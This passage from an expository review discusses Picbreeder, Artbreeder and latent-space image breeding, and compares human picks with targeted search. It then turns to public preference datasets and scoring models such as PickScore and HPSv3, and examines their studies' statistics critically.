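The site had over 85,000 visits in its first three years but just over 500 registered users, and most visitors only browsed. Secretan and colleagues found early on that people were leaving before evolving anything, so they added a button that let visitors start immediately and publish anonymously. Anonymous visitors eventually contributed 15.5% of the images.

Activity was very uneven among those who registered. One user published over 2,500 images, about a third of the collection. The ten most productive users, about 2% of the total, published over half of the top-rated images. The reported average of 26.52 published images per user can't include everyone who registered, because 500 people at that rate would have produced more than 13,000 images, far more than the collection holds. Probably only about half of them published anything. Active users influenced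 an average of 2.30 others through branching, but the median was zero.

Picbreeder avoids the compromises of a vote, but it doesn't give everyone equal influence. The collection mostly reflects the tastes of people who enjoyed breeding pictures enough to do it hundreds of times. This may not matter much for an art collection, but it would matter more if someone claimed that the collection represented what people in general find interesting.

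It is also hard to say how much of Picbreeder's success is due to branching. The Living Image Project comes closest to a control, because it used NEAT and the same kind of network but merged visitors' votes instead of letting them branch. But visitors weren't randomly assigned to the two sites, which also differed in many other ways. Imagebreeder, another site of the period, let users save images to a common pool but not continue evolving each other's, which limited every image to what one person could evolve before tiring.

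### Paying people to choose

Volunteers take part only if they enjoy the task, and a new site has little for them to enjoy. Lehman and Miikkulainen paid people instead, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for money. In each task, a person rated nine images, the entire population, from 1 to 5. Five people rated each generation for 5 cents each, so a run of ten generations cost $2.50 before any fees. The whole study used 726 people and 2,300 tasks, for a total of $115.

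The first experiment tested whether paying people to select images gets better results if a computer does some of the work first. Ten runs began with random CPPN images, and ten began with images that a program had already evolved to be unusual. The program measured features such as symmetry, brightness and compressibility, then looked for combinations that rarely occur in random images. Ten new raters per task later judged the favourites from the first and last generations. The pre-evolved images scored higher than the random ones at the start. After ten generations of paid selection, they scored significantly higher than both their own starting point and the final images of the other runs (p < 0.05). In the pre-evolved runs, nearly all the human input went into refining pictures that already had some structure, which is probably a better use of it than sorting through noise.

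Paid raters can also test the design of the generator. In another ten runs, Lehman and Miikkulainen replaced the CPPN's mix of functions with sigmoids alone. Raters found the resulting images significantly less pleasing, so the sines and Gaussians seem to help, at least with this kind of picture and number of generations.

The last experiment used a much less enjoyable task. The raters saw the same four pictures every time and judged only how they were arranged on the page. Every run started with the pictures bunched in the upper left corner, and each mutation moved one of them by up to 50 units in each direction. The arrangements from generation 10 scored significantly higher than those from generation 1. This is an easy test because the starting layout was deliberately poor, but it shows that selection by paid raters can make progress on a task few people would do for pleasure.

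The paid raters had almost no sense of steering the search, because most never saw what their choices led to. Of the 620 who worked on the image experiments, 419 did a single task and only 65 did more than four. Lehman and Miikkulainen mention an alternative closer to Picbreeder, in which each worker would guide many generations alone and pass on their favourites as starting points for others. They did not try it, so their experiments don't show whether paid workers would do better by branching than by voting.

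## Why did picking favourites find images that aiming at a target did not?

One of Picbreeder's best-known pictures is a skull, which took 74 generations to evolve. Its ancestors look nothing like it, and Woolley and Stanley compare them to a crescent, a donut and a dish. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports that left-right symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36. A rough face with eyes and a mouth came before anything resembling a skull. Users picked each picture along the way because they liked it, not because they wanted a skull.

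Researchers call such ancestors stepping stones. A search that kept only skull-like pictures would have discarded the dish, but a user who likes the dish publishes it, and someone else can later branch from it. People can also change goals halfway. Kumar and colleagues imagine a user who is evolving an egg, sees it mutate into something like a teapot, and starts pursuing teapots instead. Nobody has to foresee where a picture will lead, as long as pictures people like lead to other likeable pictures more often than average. Picbreeder's ratings give this some support, since top-rated images had about four times as many top-rated children as images in general.

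Tracing an image's lineage backwards gives only weak evidence, though, because any long chain of random changes passes through pictures that don't resemble the final one, no matter who chose them. A better test is to make the skull the target and see whether the search reaches it.

### Making Picbreeder's own images the target

In 2011, Woolley and Stanley took six pictures that users had evolved on Picbreeder and made each one the goal of an automated search. They kept the site's drawing networks, its mutation code and NEAT, the algorithm that grows the networks, but replaced the user with a score for how closely a candidate matched the target. They raised the population from 15 to 150 and ran each search 20 times, for up to 30,000 generations per run.

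The score compares a list of $n$ features, which are the brightness of every pixel and the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. With $c_i$ for a feature of the candidate and $t_i$ for the same feature of the target:

$$\mathrm{err} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - e^{-5|c_i - t_i|}\right), \qquad \text{fitness} = 1 - \mathrm{err}^2$$

A run succeeded if its fitness passed 0.75. Woolley and Stanley equate this with an average error of 5.75%, but that figure is right only if the error isn't squared. The printed formula squares it, which allows an error of about 14% when every feature is off by the same amount, so the threshold may have been less strict than they state. They also checked that fitness could guide a search at all. When they supplied the correct wiring for the simplest picture and evolved only its five weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

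| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Generations, original | Generations, re-evolved | Connections, original | Connections, re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 1 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 | none | 12 | none |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | none | 75 | none |
| Skull | 0 | 74 | none | 57 | none |

(The re-evolved figures are averages over the successful runs.)

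Comparing 74 generations with 30,000 makes Picbreeder look more efficient than it was, because the 74 include only the line that ended in a skull. But the site as a whole also needed relatively few pictures. About 7,500 published images, at 20 generations each and 15 pictures per generation, comes to some 2.3 million pictures, leaving out sessions that ended without a published image. A single failed run that targeted the skull tested 4.5 million.

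Woolley and Stanley argue that the automated runs failed because the stepping stones to an image may not resemble it. A single user had evolved the original eye with no explicit goal, and for about the first seven generations the pictures looked nothing like an eye. The one automated run that succeeded went through pictures that resembled the eye, and took 400 times as long. They think a more accurate image comparison would make matters worse, because it would penalise the eye's true ancestors more heavily.

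They also argue that aiming at a target damages the networks even when the search reaches it. Matching a picture piece by piece rewards small patches, each of which adds structure, so the re-evolved crescent needed nearly four times as many connections as the original. I find this argument less convincing. In the ten runs they report for each target, the final networks had between 15 and 34 connections whatever the target, which is far more than the simple pictures need and far fewer than the original butterfly or skull had. If the target determined network size, I would expect the sizes to vary more between targets, so the settings of the automated search may explain much of the result.

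Woolley and Stanley anticipate another objection, that evolution on Picbreeder produced the skull once and never again. They reply that Picbreeder should be judged by its steady supply of interesting pictures, not by any particular one. That seems fair, but it also means Picbreeder is no better than a targeted search at producing a skull on request.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Aiming at a target can sometimes work. Kumar and colleagues trained networks to draw the Picbreeder skull using gradient descent, guided only by pixel-by-pixel error. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, adjusts all the weights at once, each in the direction that reduces the error.

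All three attempts got stuck when they used the evolved network's own sparse wiring with the weights reset to random values. Kumar and colleagues then converted the wiring into a conventional layered network, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. The conversion preserves the original computation exactly, so they knew the new network could draw the skull. Starting from random weights, gradient descent produced a practically identical skull, and also reproduced a butterfly and an apple from the site. So resemblance to the target can be a good guide. Woolley and Stanley's result is about evolution by random mutation and doesn't extend to every search with a target.

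Kumar and colleagues were more interested in what happened inside the networks. They call the trained networks' organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured when the network stores one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled when things that should vary independently affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. A small example shows what fracture means. Both of these functions equal $|x|$ when all the constants are 1:

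$$f(x) = k\,\big(\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)\big), \qquad g(x) = a\max(0,x) + b\max(0,-x)$$

Changing $k$ makes both sides of $f$ steeper, so the function stays symmetric, while changing $a$ alters only the right side of $g$ and breaks the symmetry. At the original settings, $f$ and $g$ have the same outputs, so testing those outputs can't distinguish them.

The drawing networks are small enough to inspect completely. Kumar and colleagues did this in three ways:

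- They drew each neuron's activity at every pixel as a picture of its own. In the evolved skull network, symmetry appears early and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves don't match until the output layer.
- They changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opens the skull's mouth and another makes it wink. In the evolved apple, a single weight swings the stem. Changes to the trained networks mostly smear or distort the picture.
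- They checked whether the trained skull network was tidy when viewed along different axes, since a network's features need not line up with single neurons. Regrouping the activity into its main directions of variation helped slightly. Changing weights along random directions still distorted the trained skull and still gave orderly changes in the evolved one.

These judgements are based on looking at three pictures. Kumar and colleagues chose the printed examples to show each method at its best, and released the full set so that others can check.

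Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same flaw, but their evidence is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three tries, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets the animal version right. The researchers point out that a correct answer may still come from a fractured network, as it does with the network trained to draw the skull. This also means that better answers from newer models can't refute the hypothesis.

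### Does the difference in organisation matter?

Biologists call a lineage evolvable if its mutations often produce something useful. A 2018 study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, as summarised by Kumar and colleagues, found that Picbreeder networks commonly had separate controls for the features people would want to vary, such as the size of an apple and the angle of its stem. Users' choices plausibly explain this. Users see a picture's mutated offspring before deciding whether to continue, and they probably abandon the line if most of the offspring are broken. Picking favourites therefore also favours evolvable networks, although nobody on the site was looking at the networks. An automated score for the current picture has a much weaker effect of this kind, if any.

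Lehman and Stanley (2026) measured the benefit in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They retrained each network on one region of its picture, for instance to open the skull's mouth in small steps and close it again, repeated this for 30 cycles, and then measured the damage to the rest of the picture. On four such tasks the evolved networks had the least damage, even though the comparison networks were the best from a search over sizes, optimisers and activation functions. When the new target was an X painted across one side of the skull, every network degraded badly.

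The four original targets may have unfairly favoured the evolved networks, because they came from changing single weights in those networks and so were easy for them to reach. Lehman and Stanley therefore had an image-editing model draw two new targets, a smaller nose and a different open mouth. The evolved network still did better, though they report that not every generated target worked equally well.

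### Taste, the missing target or the growing network

Woolley and Stanley's experiment added a target and removed the person at the same time. They note that people can't re-evolve the skull from scratch on purpose either. They also note that users who arrive with a particular picture in mind often find the site frustrating, while newcomers without one frequently find something appealing within 10 to 30 generations. If that holds generally, human judgment is not enough when the person is aiming for a specific image. These observations come from running the site, without a count of attempts.

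Dropping the target is not enough by itself. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder in software and, as a baseline, made every choice at random. The random collection scored 0.080 on how well its images matched 1,824 common object names, while the human-chosen collection scored 0.089. On visual variety, the random collection scored 0.612 and the human-chosen one 0.681. Neither score has a natural unit, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret, but the human-chosen collection is also visibly richer, with one lineage that runs from a face to an eye to a frog to a car.

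The archive may explain part of the difference. Earle and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret, which found that quality diversity helps evolution towards known Picbreeder images. Such a search has a target, such as a skull, and no human judge, but an image of a dish can survive by being more skull-like than the other dishes. If the archive does help, evolution can have a target as long as survival doesn't depend only on closeness to it.

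The way the networks grow is a harder explanation to rule out. NEAT starts with tiny networks, so a user can come across symmetry before much else appears, and neurons added after a symmetric one can inherit its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues accept that this probably helps, but suggest that the absence of a target matters more, because Woolley and Stanley's search also used NEAT and still produced bloated networks. I don't think this is strong evidence, since the size of those networks hardly depended on the target.

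Other results suggest that the shape of the network matters. Lehman and Stanley added spare neurons to the evolved networks, wired so weakly that the pictures didn't change, and the more they added, the more damage retraining did. They also built networks for $|x|$ by hand. No user had selected these, but they resisted damage too, as long as the new slope was compatible with the symmetry and retraining approached it in small steps. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent also finds well-organised networks when their depth and number of connections fall within a narrow range.

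The most direct challenge to the idea that good organisation requires a search without a target comes from Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*. They kept the target and gradient descent, and added a second, small network that tries to compress the activity of the first. In one version it squeezes each neuron's map of the picture down to two numbers and reconstructs the map from them. The drawing network then minimises

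$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{picture}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the reconstruction error counts. Irregular maps are hard to compress, so training pushes the neurons towards regular ones. On the Picbreeder butterfly, this gave visibly more orderly networks than ordinary training.

The extra term rewards orderly maps, so seeing them is only mild evidence that the network has become easier to build on. Sheppard and colleagues also tried the method on a language-model-style network learning division modulo 97. Such networks fit their training examples quickly but may take tens of thousands of further steps to solve problems they haven't seen. With the extra term, the median run solved unseen problems in about a twelfth of the steps. Stanley is an author of this paper, the 2011 experiment and the paper by Kumar and colleagues, who had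 hinted that an open-ended search might be necessary. Sheppard and colleagues' results suggest that it may not be, at least for getting a well-organised network once someone has found the picture.

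## What changes when people search inside a trained generative model?

A Picbreeder lineage starts from a very small drawing network, and users needed 74 generations to get from there to a skull. A generative model trained on photographs of faces can fill the first screen with faces. Since at least 2018, researchers have built interactive evolution on top of such models. Users still pick images and breed them, but the genes are now the inputs to a model already trained to produce a certain kind of picture.

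### Breeding vectors

The early systems used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these images from real ones. After training, only the generator is needed. Its input is called a latent vector, and the space of all possible inputs is the latent space. A small change to the latent vector usually makes a small change to the image.

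Bontrager, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Interactive Evolution*, used a generator that takes 20 numbers. A session runs like this:

1. Generate. The program draws 20 random vectors, with each number coming from a bell curve of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The generator turns every vector into an image.
2. Pick. The user selects some of the images and sets a slider for how much the next batch should vary.
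3. Cross. For each child, the program takes two of the selected vectors and copies each number from one or the other at random.
4. Mutate. With 50% probability, it adds random noise to all of the child's numbers. The slider sets the noise's standard deviation, from 0 to 1.
5. Refresh. It adds two completely new random vectors, so that the user keeps seeing new features.

If the user selects three images, the next screen holds those three, 15 children and two newcomers.

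Here is a cross with invented vectors of only four numbers:

$$A = (0.8,\,-1.2,\,0.3,\,1.5), \qquad B = (-0.4,\,0.6,\,1.1,\,-0.9)$$

If the program copies the first and last numbers from $A$ and the middle two from $B$, the child is $(0.8,\,0.6,\,1.1,\,1.5)$. If mutation then adds the noise $(0.2,\,-0.6,\,0.1,\,0.4)$, the generator receives $(1.0,\,0.0,\,1.2,\,1.9)$ and draws the result. No single number stands for "hair" or "heel", so crossing two parents can have odd results, but Bontrager and colleagues found that in practice it does combine their features.

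Because the vector is short, each pick also gives more information about each of its numbers. Picking one image out of 20 for 20 rounds gives at most 86 bits. That is 4.3 bits for each of the vector's 20 numbers, enough in principle to place every number in one of about 20 intervals. With a vector of 512 numbers, the same picks would give at most about a sixth of a bit per number.

### Shoes and faces

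Bontrager and colleagues asked 16 volunteers to reproduce a picture of a shoe and a picture of a face, using at least ten generations for each. Each volunteer chose the shoe from images the generator had made. The face was either the volunteer's own or one from any public-domain photograph. The volunteers rated their success from 1 to 5, averaging 3.8 for shoes and 2.2 for faces.

People are fussier about faces than about shoes, which may explain part of the gap. A more basic difference is that the generator had made the target shoe from a vector, so at least one vector was certain to produce it, while there may have been no vector for the face in the photograph.

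The volunteers later looked through all the images they had selected, in random order, and chose the best. For faces, the best image came 79% of the way through the session on average, so the pictures were probably still improving. For shoes, it came 56% of the way through, close to the 55% expected from a random choice among ten equally good generations. The volunteers also reported finding their shoe within the first few generations.

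This is a much better result for target-directed search than Woolley and Stanley got with Picbreeder's images, where none of 20 automated runs reached the skull. The smoothness of the latent space is a likely reason. If similar vectors give similar shoes, a shoe that looks closer to the target usually is closer, and the search has fewer dead ends. But Bontrager and colleagues used human judges instead of a pixel formula and didn't test people on an older system for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the generator.

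More than half of the volunteers picked one image for its hair, another for the shape of its face, and so on, then waited for crossing to combine the traits. Many found the lack of control frustrating. One of the two most common requests was a way to keep the best image. Bontrager and colleagues write that the system keeps selected images, but their pseudo-code also mutates these images, so a user could lose a favourite by selecting it.

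### Picking or moving the numbers directly

If a picture depends on only a few numbers, a user could skip evolution and change the numbers by hand. *Interactive Evolution and Exploration Within Latent Level-Design Space of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Schrum, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches on levels for the video games *Super Mario Bros.* and *The Legend of Zelda*. Each segment of a Mario level came from five numbers and each Zelda room from ten.

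Twenty-two people tried to design the "coolest" level they could. They spent five minutes with evolution alone and five with direct editing, which gave them one slider per number and another for blending two levels. The order alternated between participants. Everyone then had five minutes with both methods together.

Of the 21 people who stated a preference, 13 preferred direct editing. If they had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 38% of the time, so the study doesn't settle which method is better. Fourteen of the 22 participants thought the combination gave better levels than either method alone, and one thought it gave worse ones. But participants always used the combination last, after ten minutes of practice, and Schrum and colleagues note that extra features would rarely make a tool less useful.

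The comments are more informative than the counts. Users who disliked the sliders couldn't tell what any of them did, and moving one would make enemies or pipes appear unexpectedly. Some who liked combining sliders with breeding used the sliders to give two levels the features they wanted, then bred from those two.

Editing numbers directly is practical with five or ten of them but not with hundreds. In *Interactive Optimization of Generative Image Modeling using Sequential Subspace Search*, Chong, Shen and colleagues (2019) worked with vectors of around 512 numbers and gave users four sliders, each controlling how much of one candidate image goes into a blend. When the user settles on a blend, the program treats it as better than all four candidates, updates a statistical model of the user's taste and uses that model to choose new candidates. In their user studies, this method came closer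 to a reference image than iGAN, an earlier tool in which people draw what they want. They did not compare it with evolutionary search.

### Five raters against an automatic score

In *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, Hall and Yaman (2024) replaced the single user with five people. Over 25 generations, each person rated 15 images per generation from 1 to 10, and images with higher average ratings were more likely to become parents. The generator was trained on 81,444 artworks and took 100 numbers as input. For comparison, they also ran the same algorithm from the same starting images, using a neural network's aesthetic score instead of the ratings.

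Both versions raised their own scores. Hall and Yaman then showed 31 new people pairs of images, each with one of the best images from a run and a random output of the generator. These people preferred the images from the human-rated run 60% of the time and those from the automatic run 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. The automatic search had drifted towards blurry images that scored well but that people didn't like.

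Mutation in both versions included a short automatic search for a higher aesthetic score. This search is unlikely to explain the human-rated run's success, because people preferred its results only 51% of the time when Hall and Yaman tested it separately. The success seems to have come from the five people's ratings.

It is less clear that breeding helped. Over 25 generations the raters scored 375 images, counting any repeats, and the final test used ten of the best. Ten favourites from 375 random images might also have beaten random images 60% of the time, but the study did not test this. Whenever two images in a generation were too similar, the program replaced one with a random image that it had improved using the aesthetic score. Raters scored 14 of these 17 replacements above their generation's average. Hall and Yaman suggest that people enjoyed the novelty. But after many rounds of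 effective selection, a replacement should usually look worse than the images around it, so the breeding may not have achieved much.

According to Hall and Yaman, one reason gains would be small is that random images from a good generator are already attractive, which leaves less room for improvement. Their attractiveness also keeps raters interested and makes it easy to add new images.

### Artbreeder: branching in latent space

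In November 2018 Joel Simon released Ganbreeder, a website where people bred GAN images and shared them by link. In *Ganbreeder.app*, he described it as "Essentially picbreeder powered by" BigGAN, a large image generator. The site later became Artbreeder. Artbreeder states that its name comes from Picbreeder and that it added models based on StyleGAN, another GAN.

On Artbreeder, as on Picbreeder, anyone could continue from an image someone else had shared. Artbreeder's new feature was crossing images made by different people, which was possible because every image from the same model had a vector of the same length. Crossing lets lines of descent merge, whereas a Picbreeder image has only one line. Users could also edit "genes", sliders that control traits such as age or the amount of red, which avoids the problem that Schrum and colleagues' users had. *The power of pictures* (2020) describes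 the site as part tool and part social network, where a popular image's "DNA" can spread through the whole collection.

*Graph2Pix* (Gokay, Simsar and colleagues, 2021) collected 101,612 portraits from the site's trending page over four weeks, along with their recorded ancestry, which averaged 20.7 ancestors per image. The researchers also mapped the images of the 200 users whose work others used most and the 200 whose work others used least. The popular images clustered in one part of the map, while the unpopular ones were spread widely. The map reduces thousands of dimensions to two, so it is only a rough guide, but it is consistent with crowds returning to the same kinds of face.

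Artbreeder grew far larger than Picbreeder. In August 2021, Artbreeder's *Extend your imagination* listed 160,147,932 images, which appears to count every image users made. That is about seventy times the rough estimate for all the pictures shown on Picbreeder in its first three years.

### What the generator never learned

Searching inside a trained generator starts people with good pictures but limits them to what the generator can produce. A Picbreeder network can add nodes and connections for as long as people keep breeding it, but a GAN's vector never gets longer and its weights don't change during the search. A generator trained only on shoes will not produce a teapot. This makes accidents like the one that turned an alien face into a car on Picbreeder much less likely.

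A small training set can tightly limit what the search can find. Schrum and colleagues had only 38 distinct Zelda rooms to train on. Their generators also learned what levels look like without learning the rules of the games, so some levels were impossible to finish. In one Mario level, the player could get through a gap only by first getting hurt, which makes Mario smaller.

Pushing the vector further out doesn't get around this. During training, the numbers had a standard deviation of 1, and every mutation adds to that. With the slider at 0.5, a lineage that mutates in half of ten rounds ends up with a variance of

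$$1 + 5 \times 0.5^2 = 2.25$$

and so a standard deviation of 1.5, ignoring the effect of the user's picks. The generator has had little practice with such inputs. Bontrager and colleagues report that images developed more flaws the longer people evolved them, and think this is the likely cause. Outside the familiar region, users got damaged faces, not new kinds of picture.

Some researchers try to loosen the limit during training instead. Hall and Yaman used a type of GAN whose generator is penalized when the discriminator can easily assign its image to an established art style. The images must still pass as art by the standards of the training set, so this loosens the limit without removing it. Automatic quality diversity algorithms can cover a latent space more evenly than a person making a few dozen choices, but they have the same limit.

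### Diffusion models and prompts

Most recent image generators are diffusion models, which start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a picture appears. The original version also adds a little fresh noise at every step. The picture depends on all of this noise and on any text prompt, so there is no short vector to breed.

Kumada, Hiwa and Hiroyasu (2026), in *Diffusion Crossover*, treat the whole sequence of noise as the genes. Their model takes 1,000 steps, so even a 32-by-32-pixel digit has about a million genes. The user picks two of ten images, and the program blends their noise at each step, using a mixing share $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

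$$z^{(\lambda)} = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z^{A} + \frac{\sin(\lambda\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z^{B}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two noise vectors. Random vectors with many dimensions are almost at right angles, so an even blend gives each a weight of about 0.71. Because the squares of the weights add up to 1, the blend has the same variance as ordinary noise. A plain average would have half the variance, so the model would receive weaker noise than it was trained on.

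The program blends noise only in the early steps and uses fresh random noise in the rest, which acts as mutation. Blending for more steps made the offspring more alike, so a search can start broad with few blended steps and narrow by adding more. The early steps fix the overall shape, which the offspring reliably inherited. Over seven generations, a mixed batch of sofas became consistently L-shaped, while the cushions kept changing.

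These are early results. Kumada and colleagues were the only users, and each model generated only one kind of object, either handwritten fives or sofas. A batch took 40 to 50 seconds, so a 20-generation session would involve about 15 minutes of waiting, though Kumada and colleagues expect faster sampling methods to help. They also describe work from 2023 that crosses text prompts and random seeds, and ImageBreeder (2025), which recombines images and latent vectors mainly to match a prompt better rather than to follow a user's taste.

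Users can steer far more directly by writing prompts than by picking images. Artbreeder adopted text-to-image diffusion models, and for *Stylebreeder*, Zheng, Simsar and colleagues (2024) collected 6.8 million images and 1.8 million prompts that about 95,000 users made there between July 2022 and May 2024. Prompts averaged about 60 words. Many named artists, and 208,000 included the illustrator Ilya Kuvshinov. Naming an artist works only if the model has learned that artist's style, so these users were often asking for styles already in the model.

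Since April 2024 Artbreeder has also held daily "remix parties". The site posts one image, and users build on it or on anyone else's entry, using more images or text. Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026), in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, studied 130,882 images from 368 parties. (Simon created the site.) They trained a statistical model on half of the parties and used it to estimate how unusual the images in the other half were.

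More unusual prompts led to more unusual images. A prompt one standard deviation more unusual went with an image about a quarter of a standard deviation more unusual, and the unusualness of the parent image had nearly twice that effect. Prompts can therefore produce images in a lineage that the parent images alone would not have led to, but only images the model can draw.

Youngblood and colleagues also report that images became simpler and less novel during a party and converged on common themes such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture. The measured decline is tiny, about a hundredth of a standard deviation in novelty for each standard deviation of time. Their estimates show that more steps from the starting image had no clear effect on novelty and slightly raised complexity, although they write that both fell. Images further down a lineage tended to differ less from their parents,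 which is stronger evidence of convergence.

Users' tastes or the party's instruction to keep some aspect of the original could produce such convergence. Youngblood and colleagues also suspect biases in the generators' training data, and acknowledge that observing the parties can't separate these causes. Running the same party on two generators with different training data would help separate them. If steampunk took over with only one generator, the generator would be the more likely cause.

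## How do public ratings steer image generators?

On Artbreeder, a user's pick determines which images get offspring, but it doesn't change the generator that produces them. Makers of image generators also collect people's choices to change the generator itself, which changes the images it produces for everyone.

Large collections of people's choices between generated images used to belong mostly to companies. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) gathered them through a public website. A visitor types a prompt, sees two images, and clicks on the better one or declares a tie. The program replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the visitor keeps choosing until they change the prompt. This resembles interactive evolution with a population of two, except that the generator makes each new image from the prompt instead of mutating the preferred one. For each comparison,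 the website records the prompt, the two images and the visitor's answer.

### From clicks to scores

A preference model turns these records into a score for any image. Most such models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If image A has score $s_A$ and image B has score $s_B$, the chance that a person picks A is the logistic function of the difference:

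$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If A leads by 1, it wins $1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 73\%$ of the time. A lead of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them. This means you can't judge how good an image is from a score of 8 without another score to compare it with.

PickScore, the model that Kirstain and colleagues trained, starts from CLIP, a neural network that matches pictures with captions. It turns the prompt and the image into two lists of numbers, and the score is high when the lists point in the same direction. Training compares the model's predictions with visitors' choices. Suppose the model gives image A a 73% chance of being picked over image B. If the visitor picked A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$, and if the visitor picked B, it is $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$. Training adjusts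 the network to lower the average loss. A tie counts as half a win for each image, which pulls their scores together.

PickScore doesn't take into account who is clicking, so it has the same weakness as an average of ratings. In the earlier example, groups 1 and 2 rated their own favourites (A and B) 5, each other's favourites 1 and the compromise C 3.2. If we treat those ratings as scores, group 1 picks C over A only 14% of the time, while group 2 picks it 90% of the time. Across both groups, C wins 52% of choices against A and 52% against B. A model fitted to everyone's clicks therefore narrowly ranks C first.

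### How well the scores predict people

Kirstain and colleagues tested PickScore on 500 choices. A model earned one point for matching the visitor's answer and half a point if only one of the two called a tie.

| Judge | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Random baseline | 56.8 |
| An aesthetic score that is popular with researchers | 56.8 |
| CLIP without preference training | 60.8 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 |
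| Human Preference Score (HPS) | 66.7 |
| People other than the visitor | 68.0 |
| PickScore | 70.5 |

The baseline is above 50 because of the half points. It probably comes from calling every pair a tie, which would earn 56.8 if about 14% of the visitors' answers were ties.

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance superhuman, but it beat the human experts by only 2.5 points, and with 500 choices, luck can easily move a score by two points. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they had to guess what a stranger had wanted from a prompt. The comparison with ImageReward and HPS also favored PickScore, because those two models had learned from other people's choices about other images. The more secure finding is that people's choices are hard to predict, even for other people.

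The test is also weaker evidence than it could be about new people, because some of the 500 visitors probably also contributed to the training data. The researchers kept the test prompts out of that data, but they don't report excluding the people who wrote them.

### Filtering and tuning

The simplest way to use a score is to filter images. The generator draws many images for one prompt, and the program shows the user the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues tried this, varying the random noise and making small additions to the prompt, such as "award-winning". Human raters preferred PickScore's top-scoring image to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time, to CLIP's top-scoring image 71.3%, and to the aesthetic score's top-scoring image 85.1%.

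The Bradley-Terry formula can put these results on one scale by converting win rates into leads. A 71.4% win rate becomes a lead of 0.91, and an 85.1% win rate becomes a lead of 1.74. So the images selected by CLIP were about level with the unfiltered images, and those selected by aesthetic score were about 0.8 below them. On these figures, filtering by aesthetic score was worse than not filtering, since people would prefer an unfiltered image roughly 70% of the time. This assumes that the three comparisons fit a single scale, which nobody tested.

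Filtering costs extra images every time, and it leaves the generator as it was. Tuning changes the generator's weights, usually to raise the average score over many prompts:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,s(x,\,G_\theta(x))\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $G_\theta(x)$ is the image that a generator with weights $\theta$ produces for it, and $s$ is the preference model's score. Some methods skip the preference model and train the generator directly on the pairs. Tuning can also go too far in raising the score, as Hall and Yaman's automatic search did when it drifted towards blurry images that scored well.

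### The public collections and their raters

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui et al., 2025) compares the main public preference datasets. The Human Preference Datasets (HPD) are used to train successive versions of the Human Preference Score, and ImageRewardDB is used to train ImageReward.

| Collection | Images | Choices | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv1 (2023) | 99,000 | 25,000 | users of an image generator |
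| ImageRewardDB (2023) | 50,000 | 137,000 | recruited annotators |
| Pick-a-Pic (2023) | 638,000 | 584,000 | visitors to its website |
| HPDv2 (2023) | 458,000 | 798,000 | annotators, 10 per comparison |
| HPDv3 (2025) | 1.08 million | 1.17 million | annotators, 9 to 19 per comparison, and Midjourney users |

Visitors reached Pick-a-Pic through posts on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and logged in with a Gmail or Discord account. The training data contain choices from 4,375 people, about 133 each on average. Kirstain and colleagues banned anyone who clicked implausibly fast or ran several copies of the website at once.

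HPDv3's annotators had to pass a test based on the judgments of professional artists. Twenty artists judged 600 pairs of images, and candidates had to agree with them on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone who generally agrees with the artists on 80% of pairs would pass about 63% of the time, while someone who agrees on 65% would pass only 12% of the time. The test therefore excludes people whose taste differs from the artists', as well as careless people.

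Ma and colleagues then trained only on pairs that nearly all the annotators agreed about (they give the threshold as 90% in one place and 95% in another). A pair like designs A and B, which splits people down the middle, is excluded. This makes sense if disagreement is mostly error, as Ma and colleagues tend to treat it, but if people disagree because their tastes differ, the filter removes the pairs that show those differences. They also report that agreement rose from 59.9% in HPDv2 to 76.5% in HPDv3, and credit the better construction of the dataset. But HPDv3 also includes real photographs and a much wider range of generators, so its comparisons may just be easier.

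HPSv3 allows for some uncertainty by giving each image a bell curve of possible scores instead of a single number. If image A's average score is 1 higher than image B's and each score has a standard deviation of 1, the predicted chance of picking A is about 68%, compared with 73% if each image had a single score.

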